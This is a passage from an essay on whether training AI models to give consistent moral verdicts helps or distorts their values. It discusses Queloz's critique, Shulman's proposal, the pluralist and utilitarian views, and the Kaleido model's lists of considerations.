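That is enough to justify reviewing a judgement, but far too little to justify changing it automatically. If sound pairs conflicted as often as mistaken ones, a conflict would not be evidence of a mistake, and the chance would stay at 20%.

Queloz warns that filtering a model's values for consistency, as one group of researchers did in 2024, can distort its picture of the values it is supposed to learn. The theory that coherence raises accuracy assumes that the right answers follow a pattern a short description can capture, and whether this holds for values is in dispute. The same doubt applies to a plan of Carl Shulman's that Bentham's Bulldog reports. Shulman would train AIs to reason in different ways, see which do best on questions whose answers people can check, and trust those AIs on moral questions. But checkable questions come mostly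 from subjects where truths fit together, so the test could select for a habit of making views more consistent, which helps in physics but may make moral judgements worse.

A pluralist can hold that conflicting considerations apply to the same act, but she has no reason to accept a verdict that changes when the options swap places. The doctor and lawyer cases fall between these two. The model has given an overall verdict on each, and a pluralist would expect reasons for the difference. But she would not expect a general formula for weighing honesty against mercy to settle both cases, so she would accept a wider range of differences than a utilitarian would.

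Utilitarians and many Kantians reject the pluralist view. For a utilitarian, every apparent conflict disappears once we know which act has the best outcome. If that is true, a conflict between overall verdicts is about as good a sign of error in ethics as in a factual subject like geography. So a developer who decides how heavily to penalise inconsistency is taking a position in this dispute, even if she does not mean to.

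It may be possible to require consistent verdicts without erasing the values that are outweighed. Queloz describes Kaleido, a model trained to list the considerations that bear on an action and label whether each counts for or against it. Given a lie that protects a friend's feelings, it lists both honesty and the friend's well-being. Queloz doesn't think that such a model can fill the gaps in its knowledge of values, and he holds that the person who has to act must judge what matters most. But such a list could help test whether consistency training has erased a value. If a model now forbids the doctor's lie and no longer lists mercy as a reason for it, the training has removed a relevant consideration along with the conflict.
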